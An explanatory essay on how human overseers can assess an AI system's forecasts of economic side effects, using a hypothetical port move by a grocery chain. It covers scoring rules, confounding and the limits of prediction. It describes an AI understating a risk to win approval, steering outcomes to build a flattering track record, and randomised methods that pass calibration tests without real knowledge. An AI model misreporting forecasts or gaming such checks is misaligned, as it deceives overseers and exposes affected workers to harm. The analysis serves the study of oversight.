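# Human Oversight of an AI's Claims About the Economic Side Effects of Its Actions

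## What an overseer is asked to believe

An economic side effect is an unintended change that an action causes in prices, jobs, output or firms. Large organisations have always produced such effects, and AI systems that buy, ship and price goods at scale will too. But the AI system that proposes an action may also be the best available source of information about what that action will do. The overseer, the person or body that decides whether an AI may act and is responsible for that decision, then has to judge how far to believe the system.

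In a hypothetical case, an AI that runs purchasing and freight for a national grocery chain asks permission to move the chain's imports to another port. It forecasts a 5% chance that unemployment around the old port will rise by more than one percentage point within two years.

To evaluate that sentence, the overseer has to judge whether the AI knows what happens to a port region when a big customer leaves, whether it is reporting what it knows, and whether anyone could tell two years later if the 5% was wrong.

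An AI's report can easily differ from what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie under pressure, treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the model's statement with the belief. An AI that believes the risk is 20% and writes 5% is dishonest, even if 5% is more accurate. If it believes and reports 5% when the evidence supports 20%, it is honest but wrong.

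It is more reasonable to demand honesty from an AI than truth because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, an agent with limited knowledge can always say what it believes but not always what is true. Developers who cannot see an AI's beliefs cannot directly reward it for stating them, so they may reward true answers and hope that honesty follows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the same obstacle. Researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true, but when they cannot, they have no working definition of its honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also proves that a capable enough agent's honest answers will, in suitable environments, be exactly the true ones, but this helps an overseer only if they already know the AI is honest.

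### Scoring a probability

Waiting two years to see what happens does little to settle whether the AI's estimate was right. Suppose the overseer is 90% confident in the AI's figure of 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the real risk was 30%. By Bayes' rule, the overseer's confidence in the AI's figure rises to about 92% if unemployment stays flat and falls to 60% if it jumps. A jump is evidence against the AI's figure, but a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and events to which a perfect forecaster assigns a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty.

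So the overseer needs many forecasts to check the AI's calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given a 5% chance should happen about 5% of the time. Even twenty such forecasts provide little evidence. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 36% chance of seeing none of the twenty happen, a 38% chance of seeing exactly one, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. No grocery chain changes ports twenty times, so most of the record has to come from other kinds of questions.

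A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being an expert. Suppose 10 of 100 port moves lead to the rise in unemployment, and three forecasters differ in how well they can tell which moves will do so. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of a rise | Rises that followed | Average Brier score |
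|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all 100 moves | 10 of 100 | 0.0900 |
| B | 40% for 20 moves, 2.5% for 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | 0.0675 |
| C | 5% for all 100 moves | 10 of 100 | 0.0925 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B gives the overseer a reason to refuse some moves and allow others. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the classic result behind this, which is that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part. The refinement part reflects how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups with different frequencies. C sorts no better than A and is also miscalibrated, so C's score is A's 0.0900 plus a calibration error of 0.0025 (0.05²).

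That penalty is tiny, given that C understated the risk by half. Brier scores penalize understating rare harms only lightly. If the true chance is 10%, stating 1% makes the expected Brier score only 9% worse. Under a logarithmic rule, whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the same understatement makes the expected score 44% worse. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI forecasters, uses a logarithmic measure for its rare-event questions and a Brier-based one for yes-or-no questions whose true probability lies between 5% and 95%. An overseer worried about a disaster with a 5% chance of happening should check which rule produced the score.

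Both rules are proper. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, credits the squared version to Glenn Brier in 1950, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives a form of the proof. If the forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *r*, its expected loss is

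*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief, so reporting the belief minimizes the expected loss. With a belief of 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected loss of 0.16 and reporting 5% gives 0.1825. If the rule used plain distance instead of squared distance, reporting 20% would give an expected loss of 0.32 and reporting 0% only 0.20, so the forecaster would do better by denying the risk.

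The guarantee holds only for a forecaster with nothing at stake except the score. In the port case, reporting 5% instead of 20% worsens the AI's expected score by 0.0225 points and may win it the approval it asked for. The economist Harford (2026) observes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often issue predictions to shape the future. A forecast attached to a request for permission is an obvious candidate for this kind of prediction.

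### Conditional and interventional forecasts

The 5% is the risk if the chain moves the imports. To judge the effect of the move, the overseer also needs to know the risk if the chain stays. If that risk is 4%, moving adds one percentage point, but if it is 0.5%, moving makes the bad outcome ten times as likely.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that we observe some event. An interventional forecast gives the probability of the outcome if someone causes the event, compared with the case where they do not. The two differ when something else drives both the event and the outcome. For example, regions where ports close or lose customers may already be declining, and would have lost jobs anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there are 200 port regions, half are in decline, and a big shipper's departure has no effect on unemployment.

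| Region | Rise in unemployment where the shipper left | Rise where the shipper stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Stable | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All | 21 of 100 (21%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |

Someone who learns only that a shipper left should forecast 21%. That is a good conditional forecast, but as an estimate of the effect of leaving it is off by twelve points. The association can also hide damage if shippers tend to leave thriving, congested ports, because departures will then coincide with low unemployment.

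In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) gives an example from elections. The Democrats might win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy might last into 2027. A forecast of a weak 2027 economy "if the Democrats win" would then be correct, but a voter could not learn from it whether electing them does harm. One remedy Alexander reports is to add the other variables to the forecast and compare only cases where those variables match. In the table, this means comparing within the "declining" row and within the "stable" row. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which nobody would ask a human panel to forecast, but an AI can do it with little effort. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method cannot correct for a variable that nobody thought to include.

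Some forecasting software already mixes up the two kinds of forecast. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, examined four models that predict a series of numbers and accept a planned path for some control, such as a price schedule. Planners run such a model under two plans and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of switching plans. Bai proved that even an ideal predictor, if trained only on observed data, returns the true effect plus a confounding term. That term is guaranteed to vanish only when the variables the model takes into account block every path by which a common cause could link the control to the outcome. In the port example, a model given the shipper's departure as an input would forecast as if the region were already in trouble, because shippers tend to leave troubled regions.

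Bai then asked each model the same what-if question twice. In one simulated history, a hidden common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and in the other the control varied at random. A model that had worked out the control's effect on the outcome would have given the same answer both times. None of the four models did so when using the control, and for three of them the immediate response was 1.3 to 1.8 times as confounded as that of an ordinary regression. Supplying the common cause, including its future values, still left more than half of the gap. Further training on 3,000 simulated series with interventions cut the gap by up to 83%, so the fault looks fixable. These are specialised numerical models, and a language model that reasons about ports in words might do better or worse. Still, the default Bai describes comes from learning by observation, and most economic data is observational.

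Checking an interventional forecast against events is even harder. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes a conditional forecast's correctness under conditions that can occur from its correctness under counterfactual conditions, which nobody can observe. If the chain moves its imports, nobody will see what the unemployment rate would have been had it stayed. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for testing forecasters in simulated worlds, which they can rerun with and without an intervention. Real events happen only once, and few of them are rare events of the kind a forecaster could be tested on.

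### Side effects and previews in AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the wider problem of unintended effects with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because a goal that mentions one feature of the world implies indifference to the rest. Designers can penalise broken vases, but they cannot list everything a robot might disturb. One proposal is to penalise any change relative to a world in which the robot stays passive. The paper also notes that side effects are a stand-in for what people really care about, which is negative externalities, or costs that fall on outsiders. The port region could be harmed as the vase could, but it is much harder to monitor.

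Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is the AI's task, *R* is a penalty for impact, and *μ* sets how much the penalty counts. To compute *R*, the AI forecasts a huge number of varied quantities, such as the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It forecasts them twice, once supposing it was switched on and once supposing it was not, and compares the probabilities. They used conditional probabilities for simplicity, but noted that a causal comparison might be preferable.

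The AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, which Armstrong and Levinstein list among the known issues, so an overseer who relies on *R* is relying on the AI's forecasts. The penalty also shrinks when the AI cannot predict an action's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein intended this for chaotic effects, so that serving a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits would not count as high-impact even if it decided a close election. But an AI that cannot predict how the grocery chain's departure will affect a port region will also give nearly the same probabilities for leaving and staying, so the penalty will be small even if the departure would do serious harm. They also warned that many AIs, each with a low impact, could together have a large one, for example if ten grocery chains left the same port.

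Recent studies measure side effects much closer to the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven language models 201 office jobs involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and found that 15.2% of runs included a change the user had not authorised. The test measures breaches of permission, not the harm that follows from them. It works because a program can replay every action and compare it with a list of permitted ones, but a labour market has no log that can be replayed this way.

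The other old idea is to have the AI describe the consequences beforehand. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI that shows its user the likely results of a command and waits for confirmation before carrying it out. Bostrom thought such a preview was prudent on balance. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* raise the good objection that the future is large, so the AI must leave most of it out, and an AI that misunderstands what people value will not know which details to point out. A preview of the port move might cover freight costs, shelf prices and unemployment but omit the cold store that local fishermen share with the chain, which could not stay open without the chain. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that when an AI is almost always right, the person checking it may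 stop being alert to the rare occasion when it is badly wrong.

### The dilemma and three proposed checks

Several lines of argument hold that economies are unpredictable beyond some limit. If they are right, then past that limit the AI is as uncertain as its overseer, and the 5% has little support. If a stronger AI can forecast past that limit, the overseer depends on a number that no human can check by recalculating it.

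The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though the experts he consulted thought them still behind on conditional ones. Three proposed checks don't require the overseer to redo the AI's reasoning. A track record compares a forecaster's past forecasts with what happened. With conditional predictions, the AI states what it expects if the chain moves and what it expects if the chain stays, so one of the two forecasts can be compared with the outcome whichever course the overseer picks. Staged deployment starts the action at small scale and expands it only if the measured effects are acceptable. The chain might begin by moving a tenth of its containers, but a port can lose a tenth of one customer's freight without laying anyone off, so the overseer would still have to guess what happens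 when the rest goes.

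## Limits on economic prediction and what each leaves to check

Economists, game theorists and writers on chaos theory have proposed at least five limits on economic forecasting. A few apply to any forecaster, but a stronger AI might overcome the rest, which apply only to forecasters limited to today's data and computers.

### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every period, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 100 units. A forecast that starts with an error of one unit lasts between six and seven periods. Measuring a thousand times more finely adds only about ten periods, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, and adding ten more requires another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not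 Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. Their main example is the weather. They write that atmospheric simulations have steadily improved at predicting the first few days, but after about ten days do worse than a guess from the local climate record.

This limit applies to everyone, since no instrument is perfect and quantum uncertainty sets a minimum error. But people measure economies far less precisely than that minimum allows, so a better-informed AI could still predict some doubling periods further ahead. How much time that adds depends on the doubling time. Ten periods are ten weeks if errors about a port region double every week, but a decade if they double every year. Heninger and Johnson give no doubling time for an economy. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) suggests only that similar considerations could apply to human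 societies, and quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how. The example makes it plausible that history is sensitive to small causes, but an overseer can't use it to judge whether two years is too far ahead to make predictions about a port.

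Chaos also leaves some things predictable. A forecaster can estimate how often it rains in March without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next March. Likewise, an AI might know how often port regions slump but not which year a particular one will. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics also drift unpredictably, and this may well be true of an economy that keeps acquiring new technologies. The overseer can at least expect forecasts to move towards the historical frequency as they reach further ahead. If an AI's two-year figure is far from that frequency, the AI should be able to name the present facts responsible and explain why they will still matter in two years.

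### Knowledge that nobody has gathered

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts an economy runs on are never all held in one place. A shipper can earn a living by knowing which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics leave out this kind of knowledge because statisticians have to group things that differ in location and quality. A regional survey might record the old port's cold storage capacity but not that the fishermen's only cold store would close without the grocery chain.

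Hayek's example of tin shows how economic side effects can spread. When tin becomes scarce, its users switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, as do the substitutes for those substitutes. Almost nobody making these switches knows what started them. Prices pass the effect on without anyone having to see the whole path, but someone who wants to forecast where the effect will end up does have to see it.

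In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek said that if someone had all the particular facts, a computer could easily put them into the equations and derive a prediction. The difficulty is getting the facts. He compared an economy to a ball game between players of about equal skill. Anyone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody will ever know all that. A spectator can still tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts "pattern predictions" and insisted that events can prove them wrong.

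This limit depends on how much data is available, so it has probably loosened since 1974. An AI that does the purchasing for a national chain sees invoices, bookings and stock levels that no statistician of that time could have collected. Hayek allowed that one mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the price system. More data does less to weaken another part of his argument. He observed that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day in response to things they did not know the day before. When one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. If a warehouse owner has never had to decide what to do without the chain's business, there is no decision to record, and an AI could only infer what the owner would do from what they have done in other circumstances.

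An overseer can therefore ask where the AI got its particular facts. "Cold-storage rents will fall near the old port" is a pattern prediction, which general knowledge is enough to support. An estimate of a 5% chance that unemployment rises by more than one percentage point depends on particular facts about who rents from whom and who would hire a laid-off crane driver. If the AI has only regional statistics, the estimate is more precise than the evidence justifies.

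### People who respond to a new policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time, and can break when those policies change. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this "Lucas critique" a turning point in macroeconomic theory, and the economist Markus Brunnermeier has extended it to AI agents.

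Suppose that whenever the chain's freight through the port fell by 20%, employers cut 2% of dock jobs. They kept most of their trained crews because the freight had always come back. A forecaster who scales up this pattern will predict that losing all of the chain's freight would eliminate 10% of the jobs. But if the chain announces that it is leaving for good, employers have no reason to pay idle crews, and the loss could be several times larger.

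This fault differs from the confounding that Bai found in forecasting software, where a hidden common cause distorts the estimate. Here the estimate can be correct, but it measures only how employers respond to temporary changes. That would be true even if the chain varied its freight at random from month to month, which would remove any confounding.

Lucas's critique applies to forecasters who extend past patterns, however much computing power they have. A forecaster who understands why people act as they do can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, if training a new crew costs as much as three months of idle wages, an employer will keep the old crew through a one-month lull but dismiss it when the freight is gone for good. A forecaster who knows those costs can predict the dismissals without ever having seen freight leave permanently.

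Sotala retells a case from Klein's research in which a professor forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism to markets, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to climb from under 1% to perhaps 10% as the government closed unproductive industries. It rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had promised. Plants that made money overall also kept their loss-making lines open. His reasoning held through a complete change of economic system, but he got the timing wrong because of facts about particular factories and ministers, which is roughly the kind of knowledge Hayek would have expected a forecaster to lack.

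An AI's good track record from a period of stable policy is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a large, permanent change. The overseer should ask whether any of the AI's past forecasts concerned a comparable change, and whether the AI can explain the decisions that produce the pattern it relies on.

### Rivals who predict one another

Forecasting people's behavior is harder when they are also making forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public can react to a forecast in a way that makes it wrong. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a related result for rivals who publish nothing and only watch each other.

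Their example is the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. If A predicts from B's past moves that B will play tails, A plays tails for certain. If B foresees this, B plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Whenever both players choose definite moves, at least one of them has mispredicted.

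Both could predict well if they randomised, since each would then only need to know the other's odds. But a rational player randomises only when the two moves look exactly equally good. Say B values winning the chips at 1.1, winning any other prize at 1, and having to buy a prize at −1. If *p* is the chance B gives to A playing heads, heads is worth −*p* + 1.1(1 − *p*) to B and tails is worth *p* − (1 − *p*). These are equal only when *p* is 21/41, or about 51.2%. At 51% or 52%, B should play one move for certain. After any given number of rounds, B could have seen only finitely many histories, so B's learning method can produce only finitely many values of *p*. If tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the chance that one of those values of *p* makes the two moves exactly equal is zero.

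That argument covers players who care only about the current round. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with players who look ahead and might use complicated conditional strategies. The theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium uses every move, and each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other's behavior. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, forecasts will also be substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". Young later called the result an "uncertainty principle" in *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning*.

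Greater intelligence cannot get around this, because the theorem holds for every method of learning. But the theorem assumes that players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves, so it does not apply to an AI that can read its rival's plans or one that faces people who predict badly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown earlier that rational players do learn to predict if they start by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other side really uses. John Nachbar replied that in games like this one it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that meets this condition.

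Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may see regularities that the players cannot use. If each player in matching pennies assumes that the other will keep to past frequencies and responds accordingly, the long-run averages settle at the equilibrium. Suppose a grocery chain wants to discount in weeks when its rival does not, while the rival wants to match it. An AI could reasonably forecast that the rival will discount in about half the weeks of the year. If it repeatedly claims to be 95% sure what the rival will do the following week, the overseer should suspect either an error or access to the rival's plans.

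More forecasters may also make an economy harder to forecast. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a simulation in which agents compete for a resource and act on predictions of the future. Even a little prediction made the agents unlikely to settle down. Agents that predicted further ahead did well when few others predicted, and got less of the resource when many did. The simulation's designers expect such systems to be highly sensitive to their starting conditions, so the first limit would apply here too. The model is biological and very simple, so it is only weak evidence about markets. Still, an AI's track record from a time when few firms used AI forecasters might overstate how well it will perform among many of them.

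### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Researchers call this performative prediction. Accurate forecasting is often still possible in these cases. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can account for its own effect and still come true.

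Suppose that publishing a price forecast *f* for onions leads to a price of 140 − 0.5*f*, because farmers plant more when they expect a high price. A forecast of 100 produces a price of 90, and a forecast of 90 produces 95. A correct forecast must satisfy *f* = 140 − 0.5*f*, which gives 140/1.5, or about 93.3, a value called a fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that the general theorem guarantees a fixed point if the outcome stays within bounds and varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

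Sometimes the probability does jump as the forecast changes. If importers do nothing when the forecast chance of a shortage is below 50%, the actual chance might be 60%, while a forecast of 50% or more might lead them to send extra supplies and cut it to 20%. No forecast is then correct, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any other is too high. In a bank run, a higher forecast makes the probability jump up instead. If a forecast below 50% reassures depositors and leaves a 2% chance of a run, while a higher forecast frightens them and raises the chance to 95%, then forecasts of 2% and 95% are both correct.

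| Case | Published forecast | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Onion price | 100 | 90 |
| Onion price | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Shortage | 60% | 20% |
| Shortage | 20% | 60% |
| Bank run | 2% | 2% |
| Bank run | 95% | 95% |

The onion case sets no limit on prediction in principle, but the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If farmers give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price of 80, the price becomes 120 − 0.25*f* and the correct forecast is 96. A forecaster who expected full belief would publish 93.3 and see a price of 96.7. Palacio-Vera notes that a correct forecast may exist without forecasters ever finding it. Prospects are better, according to the same paper, in groups with many "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If they revise their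 expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast can be possible even when the forecaster does not know how widely people believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a harder obstacle in a model of general exchange, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

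In the shortage case, no single fixed forecast can match the rate of shortages that follows it, even if the forecaster knows exactly how importers will react. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around this by randomising, at least for calibration. Here, the forecaster could publish 49% on 73% of occasions and 50% on the rest. The average forecast and the shortage rate would then both be about 49%. Calibration looks excellent if an overseer groups the two forecasts together, but separating them shows shortages after 60% of the "49%" forecasts and 20% of the "50%" forecasts. The average Brier score is about 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time.

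Perdomo proves that a forecaster with enough rounds to learn from can efficiently find calibrated forecasts of this kind, however people react. Good calibration on questions that the forecast itself affects is therefore weak evidence of skill. In one of Perdomo's examples, publishing *p* makes the event one percentage point more likely than *p* if *p* is at most 50%, and one point less likely if it is higher. Forecasts that stay close to 50% pass every smooth statistical test of calibration, but they explain none of the variation in outcomes and have a squared error of about 0.25. Publishing 0% is slightly miscalibrated, since the event then happens 1% of the time, but it cuts the error to 0.01. It is far more accurate because it makes the event rare, and therefore easy to predict.

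In the bank run case, the overseer learns little from seeing a forecast come true, because the opposite forecast would also have come true. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that scoring can reward an AI for choosing whichever forecast makes the outcome more predictable. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the AI had published the other forecast.

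An overseer can create the shortage problem by accident. Suppose the chance of a rise in unemployment is 12% if the grocery chain moves and 4% if it stays, and the overseer approves any move with a forecast below 10%. If the AI forecasts 12%, the overseer refuses and the chance becomes 4%, but if it forecasts 4%, the overseer approves and the chance becomes 12%. No single forecast can be right, and secrecy doesn't help, because the overseer is the one reacting to the forecast. The AI can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each decision, since both can be correct at once.

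### Judging a forecast by its sharpness

A forecast is sharp if it gives a probability close to 0 or 100%, or a narrow range of values. If a limit holds, the overseer can reject any forecast sharper than the limit allows before the outcome is known. Suppose somebody had shown that no forecaster could justify a probability below 3% for a rise in unemployment two years after a port move. An AI that says 0.1% would then be overconfident or dishonest, whether or not unemployment rose. Such a limit would be very useful for oversight because the overseer could apply it without knowing anything about freight.

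Economics rarely supplies a number like the 3%. Meteorologists have something like it, because they can compare simulations with the climate record day by day and see where the advantage ends. Hayek says that the particular facts are out of reach, but not how wide the resulting range should be. Foster and Young prove that somebody's errors persist, but not how large they would be in a given market. In the shortage example, any single forecast misses the true probability by at least ten percentage points, but that figure comes from an invented rule for how importers behave. In a real market, the overseer would have to estimate the rule, perhaps with the AI's help.

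The failures of human experts do not show where the limits on prediction are because, as Sotala argues, the existence of limits does not imply that humans are close to them. Sotala recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and how Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. But weather forecasting was also mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. In Tetlock's later tournaments, the superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, did better 300 days ahead than the other participants did 100 days ahead. Both groups were forecasting the same questions, so the others cannot have been at the limit. An overseer who rejects every forecast that a human expert could not have made will sometimes reject a correct one.

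If a stronger AI has passed the old limit, the sharpness of a forecast no longer shows whether the AI is well informed or overconfident. Two AIs might both say 1%, one because it has read every lease around the port and knows that other tenants are waiting, the other because it has never seen a large customer leave and assumes the calm years will continue. Asking for reasons helps somewhat, because the overseer can telephone a named tenant. But an overconfident AI can also produce a long and fluent explanation, which doesn't help an overseer who cannot check its steps.

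So the same "1%" should count against the AI if the limit holds, but should carry no weight either way if the limit no longer holds. The overseer often does not know whether it still holds, and the AI that made the forecast may be the best available authority on that.

In practice, both situations occur within a single request. The chain's AI can forecast next month's freight bill from signed contracts, and the overseer can check the forecast against them. Layoffs in the first half-year depend on the plans of a few dozen employers, and the AI may have better information about some of them than any official does. The unemployment rate after two years depends on all of that plus elections, rival ports and other events, so the historical frequency may be about the best forecast anyone can make. Predictability depends on the type of question as well as the horizon. An AI might be able to predict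 how many dockers will find new work but not which ones, or how often a rival will discount but not when.

Forecasters can sometimes predict the consequences of an event they could not foresee. Sotala cites an argument by Tetlock and Dan Gardner that there is no evidence superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, but plenty that they can answer the questions that followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Similarly, an AI that could not predict a shipping line's bankruptcy might still be a good guide to its effects a week later. The overseer should therefore ask for separate forecasts by horizon and by type of outcome, and should not treat an accurate forecast of the freight bill as evidence that the AI can forecast the unemployment rate.

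### Steering without predicting

A good objection to all five limits is that an agent can often get what it wants without predicting how. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose opponents cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made a similar point about pinball, where an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. On this view, intelligence is mostly the ability to push events towards a chosen outcome, and a capable AI would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

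That seems right, and it means that limits on prediction give little reason to expect an AI to stay weak. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* added that steering a chaotic system takes continued intervention, because small deviations keep growing and need correcting. For example, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, but only while it is switched on.

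The condition explains why steering helps with the AI's goal much more than with its side effects. The AI measures and corrects the thing it is aiming at, and those corrections make other things vary. Suppose the chain needs 1,000 containers a week, and the new port can handle anywhere from 600 to 1,000 depending on weather and congestion. If the AI sends the rest to the old port, it can promise the shops 1,000 containers every week without predicting the weather, but the old port will get anywhere from 0 to 400. If the AI had instead guaranteed the old port 200 containers a week, deliveries to the shops would vary between 800 and 1,000. By keeping the shops' deliveries steady, the AI moves the uncertainty to the dockers at the old port. Similarly, Stockfish's opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which pawns will be left on the board.

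The AI could steer the side effect too. If the overseer adds employment around the old port to the AI's goals, it can watch the figures and shift freight whenever they worsen. This may be worth doing for a few harms that everyone can name in advance, but it doesn't protect against harms nobody listed. Amodei and colleagues point out that designers cannot list everything, and this applies even more to a regional economy than to a room with a vase. Steering also requires the AI to keep its influence over the region for as long as the protection is supposed to last, so an overseer who meant to approve a freight contract would have put the AI partly in charge of a labour market.

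Steering also distorts the AI's track record. If the AI forecasts 1,000 containers every week and then makes sure that 1,000 arrive, it will accumulate hundreds of accurate forecasts. These show that it can control deliveries, but they give the overseer very little reason to believe its figure for unemployment around the old port.

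## The calibration test and forecasters who know they are tested

An AI that controls an outcome can build a good track record without being able to forecast anything else. If the overseer judges the record by calibration alone, even a forecaster with no control or knowledge can build a good one. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains every second day.

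The 50% forecaster had to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster doesn't need even that. Over a long enough record, their randomised method will almost certainly come as close to perfect calibration as anyone likes, whatever the weather does, even if it reacts to earlier forecasts. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the technical report and publication.

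### How an ignorant forecaster passes

Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather.

1. The game lasts a fixed number of days. Each day the forecaster announces a multiple of 10%, and the rainmaker, who knows all the earlier forecasts but not that day's, decides whether it rains. The forecaster's calibration error is the average gap between its forecasts and the frequency of rain on the days it used each one.
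2. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal its strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and round it, so that "70%" covers chances from 65% to 75%. Over enough days, luck shifts the frequency by about five points at most, so it rains on 60% to 80% of the "70%" days. The calibration error is then no more than ten points.
3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could reveal.
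4. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, a player in a finite game who has a good reply to every known strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does as well, on average, against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

The last step is valid because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Such a step is not valid in general. As Hart notes, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. If the forecaster never randomised, the rainmaker could make it rain after every forecast below 50% and keep it dry after all the others, much as the importers did in the shortage example.

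The proof shows that a strategy exists without giving one. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, describe one that needs only arithmetic. The forecaster says either "25%" or "75%", and counts as calibrated if it rains on no more than half of the "25%" days and at least half of the "75%" days. Suppose that after 100 days the forecaster has said "25%" 40 times and it rained on 24 of those days, which is ten points too often. The forecaster has said "75%" on the other 60 days and it rained on 24 of them, which is ten points too rarely. Weighted by how often each forecast was used, the errors are 0.04 and 0.06. The forecaster now says "25%" with probability 0.06/(0.04 + 0.06), or 60%, and "75%" otherwise. With these odds, the combined error is not expected to get worse whether or not it rains, and both errors shrink as the record grows. If one forecast has no error to correct,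 the forecaster uses that one. An AI could use this method to forecast unemployment around ports without knowing anything about ports.

A more careful overseer might check calibration separately on parts of the record. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet days, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra report that extra checks do not solve the problem. A forecaster can randomise its forecasts to pass every check in any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including every check a computer program could carry out.

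### Tests other than calibration

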